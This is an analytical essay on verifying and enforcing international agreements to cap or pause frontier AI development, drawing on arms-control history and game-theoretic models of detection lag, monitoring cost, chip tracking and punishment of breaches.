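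Saddam had good reason to worry about inspections. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior officials in Washington took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, but a refusal was poor evidence because Iraq had a reason to refuse whether or not it was cheating.

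Coe and Vaynman find the same problem between the world wars. The great powers could limit battleships because spies and newspapers could tell when someone was building one. A small excess, like that of Italy's cruisers, might go unnoticed, but the British Admiralty thought a large one would soon be discovered. Limits on armies and aircraft needed inspectors, since a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have lost faith in Britain's promise to defend it.

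During the Cold War, better satellites made some inspections unnecessary. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but by the SALT I agreement in 1972, each side could count the other's fixed missile silos from space. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they travelled on mobile launchers, often at night. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile facility at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty banning these missiles used narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

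The evidence for Iraq is particularly good because of the tapes. Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off, but that is harder to establish. Officials may also plead secrecy to block an agreement they dislike for other reasons. By 1987 the Soviet leadership had decided that its generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

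The paper suggests a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a country is complying. That works if both sides trust the inspectorate, but the CIA's use of UN inspection teams in Iraq has made that trust harder to build.

### Fermenters and data centres

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have compared missiles in fixed silos with biological weapons, as War on the Rocks describes. A silo is large and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain commercial secrets. An inspector therefore has to look closely to tell what the fermenter is used for, and sees a lot that has nothing to do with weapons.

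The Soviet Union exploited the lack of routine inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. It joined the convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected the truth could not prove it. The scale of the programme became clear to Western governments only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

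Inspectors also discovered most of Iraq's biological programme because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. An AI agreement should make it easy and safe for insiders to talk, but it can't count on a defection like this one.

A large AI training site is easy to see from outside because its thousands of chips need a building, a power supply and cooling. It is harder to tell what the chips are being used for, since the same ones can run a chatbot, analyse intelligence or train a banned model. To check that a training run stayed under the cap, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the run itself. The same information would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computers and how a company organises its most valuable work.

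Cryptography may ease the trade-off. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes methods that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine without revealing the data. The other country might learn only that a run had used less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

The War on the Rocks essay warns that even a series of such answers could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements. The other side can also store the answers and study them later with better AI. The essay therefore recommends that each country be able to check exactly what inspectors have collected and kept. Nobody yet knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

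### Six ways to watch a data centre

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' reports on their own systems cannot replace outside checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, sets out six kinds of check for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

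| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis | Some versions in common use, but with serious security problems |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Suitable devices and methods of analysis still to be developed or identified |
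| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total computing, and trusted chips repeat part of the declared work | Methods of analysis unsolved, and suitable sensors still to be developed or identified |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready to use, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and already familiar, effectiveness unclear |
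| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Already in use, effectiveness unclear |

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance. If the layers are largely independent, six mediocre ones could together be a strong deterrent, by the same arithmetic as the four 20% checks.

There are reasons to doubt that several layers of inspection would reliably catch cheating. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same staff, so a government could weaken both by picking a small, loyal team and watching their families. The technical layers could share a weakness if one country made all the equipment. Nobody can estimate the success rate of the layers that are ready now, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until there is substantial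 progress.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about timing. They think governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Most of that time would be spent building and installing equipment, so a treaty signed in a hurry after an accident might have to start before the equipment was ready.

Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, is already available on Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, it can already support credible claims about low-sensitivity work on a limited scale. Governments would need to invest heavily in data centre security before using it for the most sensitive work, which presumably includes frontier training runs.

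### Chips that nobody has declared

This equipment works only when attached to chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the checks in eight sets of proposals and finds that most of the effort goes into watching declared sites, with less going into controlling new chips and finding hidden ones. A determined cheat could therefore try to acquire new chips or use hidden ones, where the checks are weaker.

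At a declared site, inspectors can, as a crude last resort, switch off any chips whose work they cannot verify. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few factories make them. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A complete register of chips would also need the cooperation of China, which is not a member and whose foreign ministry responded by criticising closed and exclusive groupings.

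Existing chips are the hardest part of inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can still find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent if nobody is trying to hide them. The table combines their description of how a site looks from outside with the running speed that Scher and colleagues assumed.

| H100s at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
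|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual for such a small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 117 days |

The site that satellites can find has more than 600 times as many chips as the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft. A site with a tenth as many chips could exceed the draft's main training cap in under two weeks, and it might look like a supermarket from above. If A has only a 20% chance of finding such a site, the deterrence condition fails in the two-power example even with the added penalty.

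The figure of 10,000 rests on a single piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level. This shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but four misses are too few to show that it is impossible at 5 MW. Intelligence agencies may do much better with unpublished methods.

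Deliberate concealment, however, would make cheating harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Their paper gives only a very rough upper bound on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even a small fraction of those would be enough for a serious secret project.

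*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses cooperation between the United States and China, and how to turn broad safety goals into claims that someone can check through oversight, proof or infrastructure. The paper, by Chinese and Western researchers, came out on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It says that the methods differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. It does not examine how the two countries would check each other's enforcement at home.

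The AI dialogue and incident channel between the United States and China have no means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. Neither government has said publicly which of its data centres it would let the other inspect.

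## Whether cheating is found in time to answer it

Even inspectors who are certain to catch a cheat may catch it too late. The banned Soviet biological weapons programme ran for at least fourteen years before Western governments learned how big it was. A secret AI project might reach its goal in much less time, so an agreement's success also depends on the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery.

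### How long a lag patience can cover

In the repeated game between A and B, each side saw a breach after one period and raced from then on. Suppose instead that A takes k periods to notice. B then gets 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every later one, so cheating is worth

5(1 + d + … + dᵏ⁻¹) + dᵏ/(1 − d) = (5 − 4dᵏ)/(1 − d).

Keeping to the cap is still worth 3/(1 − d). It is at least as good as cheating when

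3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, which reduces to dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

If each period is a quarter of a year and d is 0.9, the agreement can hold with a lag of up to six quarters, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. If d is 0.8, the limit is three quarters. Deterring a cheat who expects to stay hidden for fourteen years would require a d of about 0.988 a quarter, and a government facing elections or a coup is unlikely to be that patient.

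The lag may also be random. If A has the same chance h of finding the breach at the end of every quarter, B does no better by cheating when h is at least (1 − d)/d. When d is 0.9, this threshold is 11% a quarter, which gives an average lag of nine quarters. A random lag can be longer on average than a fixed one and deter just as well, because B loses more from the risk of early discovery than it gains from the chance of late discovery.

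All of this assumes that A can still respond when it finds a breach. Suppose that a head start of more than four quarters settles the contest for good, and that d is 0.9. If A finds the breach after four quarters, cheating is worth about 24 to B, compared with 30 for keeping to the cap. If A finds it after five, it can no longer punish B, so B gets 5 every quarter for ever, which is worth 50. Under the formula, a five-quarter lag would have counted as safe.

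Patience strengthens the incentive to cheat. At a d of 0.95, the permanent lead is worth 100 and compliance is worth 60, so the gap has doubled. If a head start can be decisive, deterrence fails suddenly once B gains it, rather than weakening gradually, so deterrence depends on whether A can respond before then.

### A year's warning

In nuclear negotiations, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned its limits. Before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two or three months. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges, uranium stockpile and enrichment level so that breakout would take at least a year.

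The one-year breakout time was meant to give inspectors time to notice a breach and governments time to agree that it was serious and respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force. A deal with the same inspectors but only a two-month breakout time would have been much weaker, even if the inspectors were just as likely to find a violation.

AI has no equivalent of the 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that inspectors treat as roughly enough for a bomb. Nobody knows how far ahead a country would have to get before its lead became decisive. If a treaty also stops AI research but lets companies keep installing chips, every signatory's ability to break out grows while it complies. Negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal could put off a similar problem by limiting centrifuges.

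### The window shrinks during the pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) works out how this affects a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. Gan examines how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly resumed improving its models.

A follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research, δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and G the gap when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

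(1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a) months.

For example, suppose a follower is 6 units behind a leader and both advance by 1 unit a month. The follower gets 0.2 of its monthly progress from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, rather than the six it would need at its original pace, because diffusion slows as the gap closes. After six months, diffusion has fallen to about 0.25 units a month and the follower still has almost 2 units to go.

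If both sides keep installing chips during the pause, the follower's catch-up time shrinks even though the gap in capability stays the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so the follower's own research would go twice as fast after a year and four times as fast after two. In the simple example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.2 after one year and 5.2 after two. Gan's full version, which also lets research speed up as models improve, gives 12, 8.61 and 5.74 months.

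The leader's response window is the time it has to act before the follower's lead becomes decisive. It equals the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart. (Gan calls it the follower's window, because it limits how long a follower's breakout can stay hidden.) A standard like Iran's one year therefore goes out of date. Ten months is soon enough to find a breach that begins on the first day of the pause, but if the breach begins a year later, the follower will have overtaken the leader by the time it is found.

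### What monitoring has to achieve, and what it may cost

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the game, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. These payoffs come from assumptions about what governments value. A country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at another 4, and expects half of that control in an open race. The risk of disaster is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

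A country that breaks out gains 0.7 if nobody notices in time and loses 1.5 if somebody does. The chance of timely discovery must therefore be at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%, to deter it under the earlier rule.

Discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this at 32% gives the lower bound on monitoring:

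m ≥ 0.383/w.

The cost of monitoring sets the upper bound on m. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and monitoring costs each of them 27m. Neither will join if the cost is greater than the gain, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two bounds meet when w is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries a month needed | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
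|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so voluntary cooperation lasts until month 18.9. At month 24 the countries could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost them more than the agreement is worth.

Deterring cheating takes less monitoring than stopping it. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating no better than complying, but a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success. It might cheat because it overrates its own secrecy, or because a new leader wants control more than the last one did. Cutting the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.19 discoveries a month and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even if countries spent the whole gain on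 monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

Two changes would make the agreement last longer. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8. By then, the leader would restart on schedule at month 36 before a secret programme could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies. The countries could also promise to match each other's safety research and verify it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%. Restraint would then be worth more, so cooperation would last until month 25.5.

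### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The six-month gap and twelve-month catch-up time are judgments taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and no evidence supports the values for survival and control. The dates change a lot when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
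| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 60% of control in an open race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The equal-compute row is the most worrying for the United States and China if export controls fail or China builds its own chip industry. A follower that relies on diffusion slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with as much compute as the leader does not, and would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Gan also fixes the window for a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If that window also shrinks, and a lead equal to a year of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

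It is also unclear whether overtaking would be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and, at month 39.6, is still the first to reach the final milestone of AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Breaking out therefore helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for sabotage or coercion, say, before the leader retakes it.

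The risks in the game are milder than those in the scenario behind it, where racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the payoffs use the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by joining such a dangerous race, and the follower would know that. Restarting becomes worthwhile for the leader only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the shrinking window ends cooperation at month 10.4. If racing carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the leader would be willing to restart from the outset, but restraint is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

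So month 18.9 should not be read as a forecast. The shrinking is harder to avoid, because it follows from compute growing while the frontier stays frozen. It would stop if the countries also stopped adding chips. Gan treats the growth of compute as given, and leaves out false alarms, which would make cooperation harder, and repeated renewals of the agreement, which could make it easier.

### Waiting for the other side to stop first

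Nobody can cheat on a pause until both sides have stopped. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem with two firms (or countries) that advance at the same speed. Once a firm stops, it cannot start again. The risk of disaster rises with the leading firm's technology and ends when both firms have stopped. The lag here is in seeing that a rival has stopped, unlike the lag in the repeated game.

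If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is a floor and a ceiling on how far the race goes. A firm continues as long as a further advance raises its profits faster than it adds to the chance of losing them. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The ceiling is where it would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's gain from advancing is 0.8 when the two are level, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The floor is then about 1.9 units of progress and the ceiling about 3.5.

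If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past the ceiling, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. With a delay, the rival keeps gaining customers and adding risk after the first firm stops, so each wants to stop second. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, even though both firms would rather stop. If it is short enough, and the firms trust each other to be rational, they stop soon after the ceiling because holding out gains them little.

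Trust matters because the rival might be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a government that puts the risk at 1% would behave the same way for reasons it considered sound. There are three zones, depending on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational.

When trust, meaning the chance that the rival is rational, is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With medium trust, either rational firms stop immediately or nobody ever stops. With high trust, stopping immediately is still possible, and two rational firms rarely race for ever. In an example with an average delay of two units of time, medium trust runs from about 9% to 17%. At 50% trust, two rational firms race for ever at most 4% of the time. These thresholds are low because the example is extremely dangerous, with disaster expected after about one unit of time if the race continues.

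Faster news can move firms out of the medium zone in the wrong direction. The table uses the same example, with an 8% chance that the rival is rational. The second and third columns assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date, and the fourth assumes that it races until it sees the firm stop. Racing forever against a rival that never stops is worth 1.18.

| Average delay before a firm sees its rival stop | Stop on the agreed date | Keep going until the rival has visibly stopped | Stop first |
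|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

When the delay is 4, a firm does best by stopping on the agreed date. When it is 2, waiting for proof has a small enough downside to be the better choice. But if both firms wait, neither stops, because trust is too low for either to go first. When the delay is 0.5, stopping first is better than racing forever, because a rational rival will see it and follow quickly.

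Even then, success is far from certain at this level of trust. With instant detection, Fudenberg and Koh can guarantee only that two rational firms will race for ever at most about 30% of the time. An agreement that slightly improves transparency could do harm if it doesn't also build trust. Stopping in small steps might help, because whoever goes first on each step would risk very little.

### Plan A's five-year pause

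The most detailed proposal for a pause of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario better known as Plan A. It is a recommendation, not a prediction, and has superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen, a co-author, said the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They raise a shared limit on AI capabilities until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and then pause until 2040 to work on safety. Scott Alexander (2026), who contributed to the scenario, describes in *Introducing Plan A* how the two governments could check on each other without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move them all to data centres that the other side could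 audit. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. If compute kept doubling every six months, the response window under Gan's equations would be only about one month near the end of the fifth year. Monitoring would then have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes, and the leader would have to restart almost at once.

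Plan A's defence is that a secret project would have very few chips. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the two governments could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's example assumes that the follower restarts its whole programme. A secret project with 1.5% of the follower's chips, no new ones and the same access to the leader's methods would do its own research at about 12% of the normal speed. By Gan's equations, it would take about 33 months to reach the frozen frontier, compared with 12 for the whole programme. It would draw level before 2040 but would still be far from a decisive lead.

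A country could instead throw out the inspectors and use its declared data centres. Others would know immediately but would have little time to respond. Plan A makes this worse because it relies on a boom in compute. In the scenario, rising chip production pays for a citizens' dividend that grows from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The same chips would make a sudden breakout faster. If the two governments wanted more time to respond, they would have to give up some of that growth or limit how quickly anyone could switch the chips to training.

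Plan A makes it easier for both countries to stop at the same time. By 2035, they would have spent several years inspecting each other's data centres and raising the limit together. Each would have some evidence that the other was willing to hold back, and could quickly see whether the other had stopped. But this pause is reversible, so Fudenberg and Koh's ceiling does not apply. They think that threats to resume could support stopping early, but could also keep a race going beyond it.

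Critics of Plan A argue that the parties would still defect. Whatever limit the two countries choose, each could gain power over the other by building something slightly more capable. Greater fear of AI would only make them agree on a lower limit, which they would then break. Defenders reply that governments sometimes keep their word even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and that two governments frightened enough to sign might not want a secret project.

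The critics are right about small breaches. A country deciding alone ignores the danger to the other country, so it would go a little beyond the limit that is best for both. But a small breach brings only a small advantage, so it is easier to deter. A government that expects to win everything through a large breach is harder to deter. Fear of AI might restrain it, but only if it believes its own secret system is dangerous too.

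Plan A also requires developers to publish their research. Critics say this would give any new method to a hidden project, so the plan's supporters want most progress to come from larger computers, which are harder to copy than methods.

Under the plan, the agreement is not expected to last indefinitely. Alexander notes that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, lasted for decades until the final one expired in 2026, while the Iran deal "barely made it two years". The Iran deal provided a year's warning of an Iranian breakout, but that did not protect it against an American withdrawal. The United States left in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

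## Making the consequences of cheating credible

Even prompt detection can fail to deter cheating, because the cheat may expect the other parties to do nothing. Iklé's RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) considered four reactions a violator might fear: condemnation by world opinion, a political reaction in the injured country, military measures that restore the position the injured country would have had without the agreement, and measures that go further. Almost four decades later, Roberts, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question*, still called "after detection—what?" the fundamental question of compliance.

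In the earlier inspection example, A can respond to a breach by returning to mutual racing, Iklé's third reaction, which deters B if the chance of detection is at least 50%. Adding the extra penalty of 3, the fourth reaction, lowers that threshold to 29%. Both thresholds assume that A is certain to respond to a breach it finds. If B thinks A would act on only half of them, the threshold with the penalty rises to 57%, and without the penalty even certain detection only just deters B.

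### When the punisher would rather forgive

B has reason to doubt A's threat to race for ever if B breaks the cap, because carrying it out would hurt A too. Suppose B breaks the cap once, gets 5, and then apologises. If A races for ever, each side gets 1 per period, but if A forgives B, each gets 3. If B expects to be forgiven, it gets 2 more by cheating than by complying, however patient it is.

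A can solve this by asking for something in return, such as B keeping to the cap for one period while A races. A then gets 5, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. B gains 2 by cheating in this period but loses 3 in the next, which deters it if d, the weight it puts on the next period, is at least 2/3. B will also accept the punishment, because refusing would gain 1 now but delay its return to 3. In an AI agreement, the side that cheated might leave its largest data centres idle while the other side catches up.

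A threat to race if the other side cheats is less believable from a government that fears AI. If A puts the danger of racing at 60%, it expects only 2 from racing alone, so it would rather forgive B at once and get 3. If B puts the danger at 10%, it expects 4.5 from racing alone and is tempted to cheat. A therefore needs some other penalty to deter B.

A treaty can also make punishment the default. Under the 2015 Iran deal, any participant could allege serious non-compliance, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that these "snapback" sanctions punish a violator without anyone having to leave the agreement, and that the violator can win relief by complying again. Withdrawal, the more common punishment, destroys the agreement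 it is supposed to protect. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even an automatic penalty depends on governments to carry it out.

### Whether treaties need punishment at all

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that most compliance problems are not deliberate cheating. They assume that states tend to keep their promises. Officials have little time to reconsider whether each treaty is still worth following, so they follow the existing rule, and anyone in government who wants to break it openly must work hard to persuade colleagues. Treaties also reflect long negotiations, both within governments and between them. When states fall short, the usual reasons are unclear wording, a lack of money or administrative skill, and social or economic changes that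 nobody controls.

On this view, the remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Chayes and Chayes think sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They admit that their starting assumption cannot be tested. Nobody knows, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

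In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with treaties, but think we can learn little from this about the need for punishment. A school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music. Similarly, governments choose their treaties, and mostly choose ones that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues use "depth" to mean how much change a treaty requires.

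In their example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. With an interest rate of 5% a period, two periods of punishment are enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

Chayes and Chayes mention a case that supports their critics' view. Members of the International Whaling Convention fully complied with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

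Whether an AI agreement needs penalties depends on what it requires of states. A duty to report large training runs requires little, and if a government misses a deadline, help and a clearer form will probably do more good than a penalty. A cap that stops a country just short of what it believes is a decisive lead would be among the most demanding agreements states have ever attempted, and there is no record of an agreement that demanding surviving on consultation alone. But Chayes and Chayes are right that some apparent breaches will be honest disagreements, as with the American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests.

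In "Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation" (1998), the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that solving the enforcement problem makes it harder to agree on terms. Governments have to choose the terms before they can enforce them, and they bargain harder the longer they expect a deal to last.

Suppose A and B can choose between two caps. One gives A 4 a year and B 2, and the other does the reverse. Until one of them gives way, both race and get 1. Holding out costs each side 1 a year, and winning the argument gains it 2 a year for ever, which is worth 2/r if r is the yearly discount rate. In the simplest equilibrium, each side gives way at a constant rate h that leaves the other indifferent between holding out and conceding:

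h × 2/r = 1, so h = r/2.

Since either side can end the dispute, the average wait is 1/(2h), or 1/r years. That is five years if governments discount the future at 20% a year and twenty years if they discount it at 5%. More patient governments therefore take longer to agree on a cap, although their patience makes it easier to enforce.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Second place would matter less if the deal ran for only two years, so negotiators could plan to revise the terms at fixed dates. But each side might then be tempted to break the cap just before the terms expire.

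### A missile and a foam gas

Two violations from the past two decades show how much the response depends on what the cheat gains and who can prove it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s, using two kinds of test that could each look legal on their own. It first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher.

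The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied it. By early 2017 American officials were telling reporters that Russia had deployed the missile. In December 2017 the United States put export restrictions on two Russian missile companies. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers what it said was the missile's container and claimed the missile had a range of 480 kilometres. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the American military tested its own ground-launched cruise missile.

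All members of the Montreal Protocol had agreed to stop making CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas, by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using the gas to make insulating foam. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces.

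Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and shut down illegal production. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes, roughly 10,000 below their average for 2014 to 2017. Global emissions had also returned to about their level before the rise.

The foam makers had cheated because the banned chemical was cheaper. As far as anyone has shown, the Chinese government had not ordered the cheating and gained little from it, so once the story was public, Beijing had less to lose by enforcing the ban than by defending the factories. The Russian government had built the 9M729 missile for its own use, so embarrassment alone was unlikely to make it give the missile up.

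The evidence also differed in how easily others could check it. Scientists in several countries could check the air samples and publish the results. The American case relied on secret intelligence, and nobody can tell a missile's range from its container. The United States did not get all its NATO allies to declare Russia in breach until December 2018.

Finally, China could correct its violation without anyone leaving the Protocol. Washington's main way to punish Russia was to withdraw from the missile treaty, which freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. Withdrawal may also have served another purpose, since some American officials wanted intermediate-range missiles in Asia to counter China, which had never joined the treaty.

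A state may stay in an agreement even when another party cheats on purpose. Egel and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States stayed in that treaty, agreed the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 and began negotiating what became START I, although the Soviet government did not deal with the violation until 1989. The United States could safely wait because a radar takes years to build and does not win a war by itself.

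A company that secretly exceeded a training cap might be like the Chinese foam makers that used banned CFC-11, and its government might be glad to stop it. A secret state project would be more like Russia's 9M729 missile, which the United States said violated the INF Treaty. But a government caught running such a project could blame a company.

### Four ways to answer an AI breach

A government that responds to an alarm may be punishing an honest country. Let H be what it saves by responding to a real breach and F what it loses by responding to a false one. It should respond when the chance that the breach is real is at least F/(F + H). If a mild trade restriction has an H of 2 and an F of 0.5, the threshold is 20%. If an attack on a data centre has an H of 3 and an F of 12, the threshold is 80%. In the earlier false-alarm example, the chance of cheating was 39% after one alarm and 88% after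 two independent alarms. One alarm would therefore justify the restriction, but the attack could be justified only after the second.

| Response | Who pays | Speed | After a false alarm | Danger of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Everyone, through the shared disaster risk | Months | Countries can stop again but keep what they have built | A new race |
| Trade and chip restrictions | Both economies, and third countries | Months to years | Governments can lift them, but buyers may not return | Retaliation in trade |
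| Sabotage | The target first, then perhaps both sides | Hours to months | The target can repair equipment more easily than trust | Highest |
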